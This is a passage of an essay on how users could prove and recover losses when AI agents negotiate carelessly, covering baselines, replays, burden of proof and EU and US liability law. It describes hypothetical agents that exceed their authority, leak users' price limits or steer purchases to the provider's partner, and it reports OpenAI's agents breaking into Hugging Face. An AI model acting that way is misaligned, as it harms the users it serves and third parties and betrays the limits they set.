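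Industry standards show the same split between competence and other qualities. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed records to prove that a user authorised a purchase, but not that the purchase was a good one. A company can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI, regardless of how well a particular agent works. AIUC-1, a standard for agents from a company that also arranges insurance for them, is closer to a performance floor because it requires outside testing for false statements and unsafe use of tools. Its requirements apply to every kind of agent, so someone would still have to add requirements for specific tasks, such as reading the lease before settling a deposit dispute.

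## How can it be shown that poor work by an agent caused harm?

A reviewer can use a log to prove that an agent never opened a tenant's lease, and repeated tests to prove that it rarely does, but neither proves that the tenant lost money. Harm is the difference between what the tenant received and what the tenant would have received otherwise, so its size depends on which alternative the reviewer picks as the baseline.

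### Compared with what?

The table takes the $400 settlement and invents a result for each alternative.

| Baseline | What the tenant would have received | Harm from settling at $400 |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, and the tenant gives up | $0 | None. The tenant is $400 better off. |
| No agent, and the tenant phones the landlord | $700 | $300 |
| A competent agent | $900 | $500 |
| The best agent on the market | $1,000 | $600 |

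Real test scores also look good or bad depending on the baseline. Liu scores the value an agent wins from 0, for no deal or a deal exactly at the user's limit, to 1, for the best terms a faithful agent could have reached. The most successful of the 17 models averaged 0.32, and the careful program averaged 0.70. The model's users therefore did 0.32 better than with no deal, 0.38 worse than with the careful program, and 0.68 worse than with the best terms.

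A regulator deciding whether a service should exist might sensibly compare its results with what users would get without an agent. But if compensation depended on that comparison, a provider could do careless work for users who would otherwise have given up, without having to compensate them, and those users often need the help most. Comparing the agent with the best one available is too demanding. If the best agent would have recovered $1,000, a competent agent that recovered $900 would have "harmed" its user by $100.

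In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the actual result with the likely result of competent work. The same baseline makes sense for AI agents, because the provider is then responsible only for the loss caused by falling below the minimum standard. For unauthorised deals, it makes little difference whether the comparison is with a competent agent or with no agent. Sebastian Heyneman would not have bought a sponsorship in Davos in either case.

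### The lost plea bargain

In a plea bargain, a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. When a defence lawyer's mistake loses a client such a deal, American courts have to reconstruct what the two sides might have agreed, because nobody keeps a record of it. In *Missouri v. Frye*, Justice Anthony Kennedy (2012) noted that guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones, and concluded that the right to a fair trial was not enough to protect defendants from bad bargaining.

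The baseline in these cases depends on which choice the lawyer's mistake affected. In *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985), a man pleaded guilty after his lawyer misinformed him about when he could apply for parole. His alternative was a trial, so he had to show a reasonable probability that he would have insisted on one with correct advice. He lost because he had never claimed that he would have gone to trial.

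Anthony Cooper shot a woman in Michigan, and prosecutors twice offered to recommend a sentence of 51 to 85 months. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), he refused, allegedly because his lawyer told him that the state could not prove intent to murder when the bullets had hit her below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he received 185 to 360 months. Five of the nine justices rejected Michigan's argument that a fair trial had removed any harm, since Cooper had lost the chance of a much shorter sentence because of the bad advice. Before the verdict, he had told the trial court that he was willing to plead guilty, which was better evidence that he would have taken the deal than regret expressed afterward. The Court ordered the state to offer the deal again and left the trial judge to decide whether to change the convictions and sentence.

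Missouri charged Galin Frye with driving on a revoked licence, for which it had already convicted him three times. The prosecutor wrote to Frye's lawyer offering two plea deals, the better of which was a lesser charge and a recommended 90 days in jail. The lawyer did not tell Frye, and both offers expired on 28 December 2007. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and was sentenced to three years in prison.

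Kennedy wrote that, to prove he would have had a better result, Frye had to show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer, that the prosecutor would not have withdrawn it, and that the judge would have approved it. The first was easy to show, because someone who pleads guilty without a deal would very likely have done so for a lighter sentence. The other two were doubtful, because police arrested Frye for committing the same offence again on 30 December, days before the hearing at which a judge would have considered the deal. The justices sent the case back to the Missouri Court of Appeals, which took up these questions in *Galin E. Frye v. State of Missouri*. A later Missouri opinion quotes the court's 2013 ruling that prosecutors can generally withdraw even an accepted offer until the trial court approves it.

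To show harm in the deposit dispute, one must similarly show that an agent that read the lease would have found grounds to ask for more, that the landlord would have been willing to pay more, and that the tenant would have preferred waiting to taking $400 at once. Each step has its own evidence, such as the wording of the lease for the first or, for the last, a message in which the tenant mentioned needing the money by Friday.

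Several steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen. If three independent steps each have a 70% chance, all three happen only 34% of the time (0.7³). A tenant could therefore prove that each step toward a better settlement was more likely than not, but fail to prove that the settlement itself was more likely than not. Kennedy required a reasonable probability of each step and of a better end result, but did not explain how courts should combine these probabilities.

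Justice Antonin Scalia (2012), dissenting in *Missouri v. Frye*, called predicting whether a plea bargain would have gone through "retrospective crystal-ball gazing posing as legal analysis". Prosecutors and judges have wide discretion over plea bargains, and he knew of almost no cases on when they should refuse one. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, expected the prediction to be manageable in most cases, because local prosecutors and judges know which bargains are normal.

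Scalia's objection is strong when a court has only one file. A landlord has at least as much freedom as a prosecutor to refuse a deal, and may not be accountable to anyone. But a provider's records of similar disputes contain the kind of knowledge that Kennedy could only assume.

### The case within a case

Clients who sue their lawyers for money also have to show that the poor work caused harm. If a lawyer missed the deadline for filing a lawsuit, the client usually has to prove that the lawsuit would have succeeded. The court hearing the malpractice claim then has to try the missed lawsuit too, and lawyers call this the "case within a case". In many American states the client must also show that the original opponent could have paid the judgment.

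This method could spare the tenant from guessing how the landlord would have bargained. A judge could read the lease, look at photographs of the flat and decide how much of the deposit the landlord owed. Suppose the judge decided on $1,000. The tenant could then argue that a competent agent would have recovered that sum in a small claims court if the landlord refused to pay, so the careless settlement cost up to $600, less the expense of going to court. Frye had no similar entitlement to rely on, because no defendant has a right to a plea bargain.

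The argument fails if the tenant would never have gone to court, and many people wouldn't go to court over $600. It also fails when the law doesn't fix what the user should get. If an agent sells its user's old bicycle too cheaply, the law gives a judge no correct price to compare with the sale price.

### A loss that shows up only in the average

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the employee pilot that Liu cites, shows how to measure such a loss. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then spent a week haggling on their behalf without consulting them again.

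Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one market was real, with employees exchanging the actual goods in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. All the agents in that market used Opus, so nobody lost real money through having the weaker model.

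In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average, which is a lot when the median price across all the markets was $12. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Buyers represented by Opus also paid about $2.45 less for the same item.

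The employees rated deals made by Opus (4.05) and Haiku (4.06) as almost equally fair, on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

An average can show a difference that individual people can't see in their own sales, because prices also vary for many other reasons, such as who else is bidding. Anthropic's published significance test implies that the price gap between the two markets had a standard deviation of about $9 from item to item, more than twice the average gap. If the gaps roughly followed a bell curve, Haiku got the better price for about one item in three. Someone selling one bicycle sees only one price, whereas much of this variation cancels out over 44 items.

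The survey is weaker evidence than the prices. A split of 17 to 11 is consistent with no preference, but also with a fairly strong preference for Opus. The employees were ranking everything they had bought and sold, so they might reasonably prefer a market where they paid a little more but got something they really wanted. A buyer can also overpay by $2 and still consider the deal fair. But the employees saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. A tenant sees only one settlement, so they have even less chance of noticing a loss.

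The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues. The gap could be quite different against a landlord who wants to keep the money. The gap does not prove that Haiku's work was deficient, either. Haiku may have been a competent negotiator but worse than Opus, in which case the $3.64 measures Haiku against the best agent and would not justify compensation.

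Evidence about a group is still useful when nobody can identify which members were harmed. If an agent routinely fails to read tenants' leases, a regulator could order the provider to fix the problem without working out which tenants would have got more. The regulator could also make the provider pay every tenant the average loss, though this would give too much to tenants whose landlords would never have raised their offers and too little to some others.

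A policy that benefits a group can also hurt an individual in it. Scalia imagined a lawyer who builds a reputation for toughness by advising clients to reject all but the most favourable offers. Some clients would get longer sentences so that later ones could get better deals. A provider could make its agent negotiate the same way, and landlords who learned this might start making higher offers. A tenant whose landlord walked away would have lost $400 because of a policy that benefited users as a whole.

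### Replaying the deposit dispute

Investigators can do something like Project Deal for a single tenant with a replay, which reruns the recorded dispute with a reference agent in place of the original. A reference agent is one of known competence, such as one that has passed tests on the written policy for deposit disputes.

The reference agent receives the lease, the tenant's instructions and the messages that the original agent had, and nothing that came to light later. It takes over just before the original agent accepted $400. From then on, a simulated landlord has to supply the replies.

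Suppose that the investigators run 200 replays. The reference agent wins $900 in 70 of them and settles for $400 in the other 130, so the estimated chance that competent work would have won $900 is 35%. The margin of error for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.066

which gives a range of about 28% to 42%. The tenant would lose under a more-likely-than-not rule, since the whole range is below 50%. A 35% chance might satisfy *Strickland*'s reasonable probability.

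*Settlement Malpractice* proposes a third rule, which is to pay for the lost chance itself. Here that comes to 0.35 × $500, or $175. The next table applies all three rules to this tenant and to 1,000 tenants in the same position.

| Rule | Payment to each tenant | Total for 1,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, with full compensation | $0 | $0 |
| Reasonable probability, with full compensation | $500, if 35% is enough | $500,000 |
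| Lost chance | $175 | $175,000 |

With a competent agent, about 350 of the 1,000 tenants would have received another $500, so together they lost about $175,000. Under the first rule the provider pays nothing, and under the second it pays almost three times the loss. *Strickland*'s low threshold does not cause overpayment in criminal cases, because a prisoner who wins gets a new hearing, not money. Lost-chance payments of $175 per tenant add up to the right total, but they underpay the 350 who lost $500 and overpay the 650 who lost nothing.

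American courts have accepted claims for lost chances mainly in medicine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's highest court let a claim proceed over a late cancer diagnosis that had allegedly cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, even though he would probably have died anyway. English courts also allow such claims against lawyers. *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995) concerned solicitors who failed to warn a company about liabilities it might take on when it bought a retail business. The company had to prove that it would probably have asked the seller for better terms, but only that there was a substantial chance the seller would have agreed. The compensation would depend on how large that chance was.

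The English rule would suit the deposit dispute quite well. The tenant would have to prove what they would have done, which they know better than anyone, and only the landlord's response would be treated as a matter of chance.

A fair calculation should also include replays that go worse than the original. Suppose that in 20 of the 130 unsuccessful replays, the landlord withdrew the offer and paid nothing. The average gain from competent work would then fall from $175 to $135:

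(70 × $500 − 20 × $400) ÷ 200 = $135

### Would the real landlord have answered the same way?

The range of 28% to 42% allows only for chance variation among 200 runs. The investigators could narrow it by running 2,000, but that wouldn't correct the error if the simulated landlord behaved differently from the real one. Suppose the reference agent wins $900 in 10% of replays against a stubborn landlord and in 60% against a nervous one. The lost chance is worth $50 with the stubborn landlord and $300 with the nervous one, and in the second case the tenant would win even under the more-likely-than-not rule. GPT-4.1's marketplace scores in May and August suggest that differences this large are realistic.

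A script removes some of this uncertainty by fixing how the other side behaves. In one of Liu's negotiations, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that it could not accept less than $145, and the company settled at exactly $145. Replaying the negotiation without that admission would show how much it cost against this script, though a real company might have refused to go above $140.

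Investigators also have to decide which replays to count. Liu estimates that two language models lost about 0.3 of the available value when the user's limit was revealed, but this estimate counts only pairs of runs in which both reached a deal and the model had otherwise kept the limit secret. Over all pairs, the loss was 0.12 to 0.21, partly because the models had already revealed the limit in up to 42% of the ordinary runs. The larger figure is more relevant to a user whose agent gave the limit away, since a competent agent would have kept it secret. But it leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal, and the added sentence also reduced the share that ended in a deal by 11 to 18 percentage points.

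One way to check the simulation is to replay the original agent as well. If it settles for $400 almost every time, the simulated landlord at least reproduces what happened. If it wins $900 in 30% of replays, the simulated landlord may be too generous, or the original agent may have been unlucky. Either way, the difference in competence would account for only about five percentage points of the reference agent's 35% success rate.

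Investigators can also compare simulated landlords with real ones. Suppose 25% of the real landlords in the provider's records raised their offer after an agent cited the lease, but 60% of the simulated landlords did. The replays would then exaggerate the tenant's loss. Evidence about the tenant's own landlord, such as what that landlord paid other tenants who pressed for more, is better still.

The reference agent also needs the right information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through AI agents, and the company then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did, but the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61%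 of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose the deposit tenant had an email in which the landlord promised to return everything, but never told the original agent about it. Giving the email to the reference agent would mean blaming the original agent for the tenant's omission. Withholding it could be unfair to the tenant, because a competent agent might have asked whether the landlord had promised anything in writing. The best solution is probably to let the reference agent ask questions, and reveal the email only in replays where it asks about written promises.

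Scalia's objection still applies to a replay, because a replay also estimates what someone with a free choice would have done. But both sides can change the assumptions and see how much the result changes. If the reference agent wins $900 in most replays against every realistic landlord, the tenant has good evidence of harm. If the result depends on which landlord the investigators simulate, the outcome of the case will depend on who has the burden of proof.

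## Who should have to prove the harm?

If the landlord refuses to say whether they would have paid $900, neither the tenant nor the provider can prove what a competent agent would have recovered, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

A rule on the burden of proof must set who has to prove the disputed fact and how sure the court must be. In the replay example, there is a 35% chance that competent work would have recovered more, so a tenant who had to prove this was more likely than not would lose. The tenant would also lose if the provider had to prove that competent work would probably not have recovered more, because the chance of that is 65%. Moving the burden therefore matters mainly when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, or when one side must meet a higher standard of proof.

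### Where the law already moves the burden

In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that two murder defendants' refusal to testify suggested guilt. These comments violated the Constitution, but California's courts let the convictions stand. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that such an error did not contribute to the verdict. It noted that the common law originally put this burden on whoever benefited from an error.

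Seventeen years later, in *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court required the client to prove the harm, partly because the state cannot prevent a defence lawyer's mistakes. A provider is more like the state in *Chapman*, because its own product made the mistake. But *Chapman* requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is too strict for a dispute over $500. A provider could almost never prove to that standard that a landlord would have refused to pay more, so it would have to pay nearly every time its agent was careless.

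States can protect defendants more generously than *Strickland* under their own constitutions, and some do:

- In Alaska, under *Risher v. State* (1974), the client only has to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the lawyer's incompetence contributed to the outcome.
- Hawaii's courts ask whether the lawyer's errors possibly weakened a potentially good defence. The client need not show that the verdict would probably have changed.
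- New York asks whether the client received "meaningful representation" overall. Its courts treat harm as significant but not indispensable.
- Massachusetts, under *Commonwealth v. Saferian* (1974), asks whether serious incompetence probably cost the client an available and substantial ground of defence. Its courts consider this at least as favourable to defendants as *Strickland*, so the difference may be small.

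The client still has the burden of proof in all four states, but has something easier to prove. The Massachusetts question would suit the deposit dispute well, because the tenant could answer it by pointing to a lease clause that limits deductions, without knowing how the landlord would have replied. New York's test might be less helpful if the agent had done everything else well. There seems to be no good evidence on whether these tests lead to many more successful claims.

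Trust law, which governs trustees who manage property for beneficiaries, goes further. Once a beneficiary proves a breach of duty and a related loss, many American courts make the trustee prove that the breach did not cause the loss. In *Brotherston v. Putnam* (2018), a federal appeals court in Boston applied this rule to an investment company whose employees' retirement plan offered the company's own funds. The employees still had to show a loss first, which they could do by comparing the plan's returns with those of index funds. Other federal appeals courts had left the burden of proving causation with the employees in similar cases.

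### Should the user have to prove everything?

This is the ordinary civil rule, and there are good reasons for it. Only the tenant knows whether they would have waited a month for more money. The rule also discourages opportunistic claims. A user could tell an agent to settle quickly, then spend the money and demand the rest from the provider. If such claims succeeded, other users would pay for them through higher prices.

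But the provider has most of the other evidence. It has the log, the model and the results of thousands of similar disputes, while the tenant cannot run a replay without access to the agent. A provider could therefore cause large total losses and pay almost nothing, even though only it can correct the agent.

### Should the provider have to disprove harm?

Moving the burden of proof to the provider would sometimes compensate people who lost nothing. Suppose a share *q* of the users who received careless work each lost *L*, and no evidence shows which ones. If users must prove harm, nobody receives anything, and the average uncompensated loss is *q* × *L* per user. If the provider must disprove it, everyone receives *L*, and the average overpayment is (1 − *q*) × *L*. In the deposit example, where *q* is 35% and *L* is $500, the average uncompensated loss is $175 per tenant and the average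 overpayment is $325. If a dollar of overpayment is as bad as a dollar of uncompensated loss, the burden should move only when more than half of these users lost money.

They may not be equally bad. A $500 loss can mean missed rent for one tenant, whereas a provider can spread $500 over thousands of customers. If an uncompensated dollar is *w* times as bad as an overpaid one, the provider should have the burden when

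*q* > 1 ÷ (1 + *w*)

If *w* is 2, the threshold is one third, and the deposit example just passes. The law has traditionally held that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. That view implies a much higher *w*, which helps explain why *Chapman* is so strict.

The formula assumes that the evidence stays the same whoever has the burden of proof. But a provider that would lose $500 without evidence has a reason to run replays and keep good records. Fewer cases would then remain unclear, so the formula understates the benefit of moving the burden to the provider.

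Trust law offers a way to filter out weak claims. The tenant would first have to show that the agent skipped a required step and that this plausibly cost them money, for example because the lease entitled them to more than $400. The provider would then have to prove that competent work would probably not have recovered more. A tenant who had ruined the carpet would fail at the first stage. If the tenant had told the agent to take anything it could get by Friday, the claim would probably fail at the second stage, because the provider could produce the message.

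This rule seems best for routine tasks. It is harder to justify for an unusual task, such as selling a rare violin, because the provider may have no comparable sales to consult and know little more than the user.

### Which failures should count as harmful without proof?

Courts presume prejudice for a few kinds of failure by lawyers, and three failures by AI agents resemble them.

A user should not have to prove harm when an agent acts outside its authority. Robert McCoy did not have to prove prejudice when his lawyer conceded, against his instructions, that he had committed the killings. Similarly, if the tenant had told the agent to accept nothing below $900 and it accepted $400, the provider should pay the difference unless it can get the settlement cancelled. The log would contain the instruction, and the provider could have enforced the limit in code. But a user who learns of an unauthorised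 deal and chooses to keep its benefits should not also receive compensation.

American law on electronic payments already has a similar rule that a bank must prove its customer authorised a disputed transfer. However, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, and it is unclear how this exception applies to software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear the losses. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that the bank also blocks outside agents from customers' accounts. A user whose agent overspends may therefore have no claim against the bank, which makes a claim against the provider more important.

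If an agent pays $25 extra to buy from its provider's commercial partner, its conduct would meet a test like the one in *Cuyler*, which does not require proof that the conflict of interest changed the verdict. Agency law also requires a human agent to hand over a secret commission even if the principal lost nothing. This remedy is especially useful for AI agents because the commission appears in the provider's accounts, so nobody has to estimate what a loyal agent would have bought.

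An agent that fails to file a tenant's small claim by the deadline, despite being told to, is the closest parallel to a lawyer who ignores an instruction to appeal. A court can give a prisoner back the chance to appeal, but a provider usually cannot reopen a missed deadline, so it should pay what the claim appears to have been worth unless it can show that the claim would have failed.

Opportunistic claims should be fairly rare for all three failures, since the log or the provider's accounts would usually show what happened. Vague instructions are the main difficulty. A user who tells an agent to "do whatever it takes" to get a speaking slot may later regret what the agent did to get it, and someone would have to decide what those words permitted.

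A careless omission should join the list of failures presumed harmful only if tests or past disputes show that it usually costs users money. Courts presume prejudice when a lawyer entirely fails to test the prosecution's case because harm is so likely. The deposit agent's failure resembled that one, since it didn't read the lease or ask for anything, but the chance of harm in this example was only 35%.

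### What if the provider has no log?

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Yao's proposal on missing logs would apply the same idea to AI agents, so that a provider could not gain by recording less. Existing American law may not go that far. A federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. A provider that never kept detailed logs might therefore avoid that instruction.

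A rule for agents could instead require providers to keep logs until the deadline for a claim passes. If a log is missing, the rule could presume that the agent skipped any step the log should have recorded. An honest provider could still lose a case because of a technical fault, though backups should make this rare. The presumption should cover only what the log would have shown. A missing log is a reason to assume that the agent never read the lease, but it is weak evidence about whether the landlord would have paid $900.

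### Proving harm for a group, or paying from a fund

Employees at an Iowa pork-processing plant used group evidence in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Their employer had not recorded how long they spent putting on and taking off protective clothing, so an expert estimated the average time from 744 videotaped observations. The Supreme Court let the employees rely on the estimate. The EU's highest court accepted group evidence about defects in a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, according to Mondaq. Under that ruling, courts could treat a device as defective if it belonged to a product group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty.

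For AI agents, group evidence can show losses that no individual could detect, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* did. It also gives the provider a good reason to correct common errors. But average payments are inexact, and lawyers might bring weak group claims hoping that providers will settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

A compensation fund can pay injured people without proof of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability for harm by AI agents (the stick), legal immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net). The United States has a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. If an injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

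For the deposit service, a fund might pay $150 to anyone whose agent settled without reading the lease. If 1% of users received this, it would cost $1.50 per dispute, which is a lot to add to a $3 fee but would spare users a legal fight. Because nobody would need evidence about the landlord, a fund would also be the easiest system to exploit, so payments would have to stay low. If every provider paid the same contribution, careful providers would subsidise careless ones. Contributions should rise with a provider's failure rate to prevent this, but measuring that rate would require some of the investigation the fund was meant to avoid.

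### The deposit dispute under each rule

The table shows what the tenant would receive in two cases where the log proves that the agent never opened the lease. In one, nobody can say how the landlord would have reacted. In the other, both sides accept a replay-based estimate of a 35% chance of recovering $900.

| Rule | No evidence about the landlord | Replay shows a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant proves everything | $0 | $0 |
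| The provider must show that harm is unlikely | $500 | $0 |
| The provider must disprove harm beyond a reasonable doubt | $500 | $500 |
| Harm is automatic for the three listed failures | $0, as carelessness is not listed | $0 |
| Missing records count against the provider | $0, as the log is complete | $0 |
| A group proves an average loss of $175 | $175 | $175 |
| A fund pays a fixed sum | $150 | $150 |

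The rules in these rows can be combined. If the provider has the burden of proof, it risks owing $500 until it produces a replay. Once it does, it owes nothing, even though the tenant lost a real chance of more money. A court that also compensated lost chances would award $175 once it had the replay. The provider would still have a reason to produce good evidence, and the tenant would receive some compensation.

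### What will the new European rules cover?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) combines several of these rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it.

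The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each of the following steps easier:

- If the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
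- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions, but it cannot use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

These rules would suit the deposit dispute quite well, but they do not cover it. The directive applies only to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. ActuIA confirms that it does not cover financial loss alone. The product must also be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people can expect, and an agent that negotiates poorly is not obviously unsafe.

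There may be a narrow exception, because the directive covers material losses that result from a listed kind of damage. If a defective agent deleted the tenant's only photographs of the clean flat, and the tenant lost the deposit because of that, the deposit might count as a loss resulting from the destroyed data. A tenant whose agent ignored the photographs could not make this argument.

National contract law still applies, and a 2019 EU law on digital content and services makes the seller prove that a consumer service matched the contract. But the EU law's main remedies are fixing the service, reducing its price or ending the contract, and these are worth at most $3 to a user of the deposit service. The law leaves compensation for other losses to each country.

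The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The tenant could have used the presumption to link poor design to the $400 settlement, but not to show that the settlement cost them money.

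Some members of the European Parliament want the directive back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kokalari's answer does not help the tenant, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI and does not itself give users a right to compensation. In an exchange with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the socialist member Brando Benifei discussed this gap and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system.

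### Moffatt and the terms of service

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page of the website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

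The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had the ordinary civil burden of proof, but Air Canada's silence about the fare made that burden somewhat easier to meet. Moffatt said that an employee had quoted about C$380 for each flight. Air Canada denied this in general terms but didn't say what the fare would have been, although it was best placed to know. The tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, accepted the C$380 figure and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

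That reasoning could help the tenant if a provider refused to release its records of similar disputes. But the comparison is limited because the chatbot only gave information, so it was not an AI agent, and it belonged to the company on the other side of the deal. The airline also knew its own fares, whereas a provider does not know what a particular landlord would have paid.

Air Canada's contract might have protected it, but the airline never gave the tribunal the terms it relied on, so that defence failed for lack of proof. An AI provider would be unlikely to repeat the mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's standard consumer terms offered the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was higher. Under a similar term, a tenant who had lost $500 could recover $100 at most. The American version also sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred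 class actions. The Supreme Court upheld that kind of ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about $30 of sales tax on a phone. A more generous burden of proof would therefore do little to help American users unless lawmakers also restricted these terms.

### Would the American bills help an agent's own user?

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would protect people other than the agent's user. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks among the strongest so far, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held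 liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under a third-party rule, a landlord deceived by an agent might be better placed to sue the developer than the tenant the agent was working for.

This emphasis on outsiders is understandable after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face this summer. Outsiders never agreed to the provider's terms and could not have chosen a better agent. But many users also could not judge the agent's quality or negotiate the terms.

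Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make large platforms give consumers' authorised agents access to their services (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The draft also provided for technical standards that would create auditable records of what an agent did for its user (DLA Piper, 2026). Such records would help the tenant prove that the agent never opened the lease, but would not show what the landlord would have paid.

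Broader proposals leave more room for a user's claim. The draft Trump America AI Act would give developers and the companies that deploy AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026), but it is unclear whether a poor settlement would count. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, is the most likely to help. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, developers would be liable for harm to a "business or consumer" through defective design or failure to warn. The bill also has a section on unconscionable limits to liability. Its definition of harm appears to include financial injury, so a tenant might be able to sue if the provider had designed the agent to settle without checking the lease.

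Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on AI risk, would do less for the tenant. One would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other, a product liability bill, would void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto another business (Future of Life Institute, 2026). This would protect a small company that builds a deposit service on someone else's model.

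The Trump administration also favours using liability to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to cause conflict over who pays. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these bills, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
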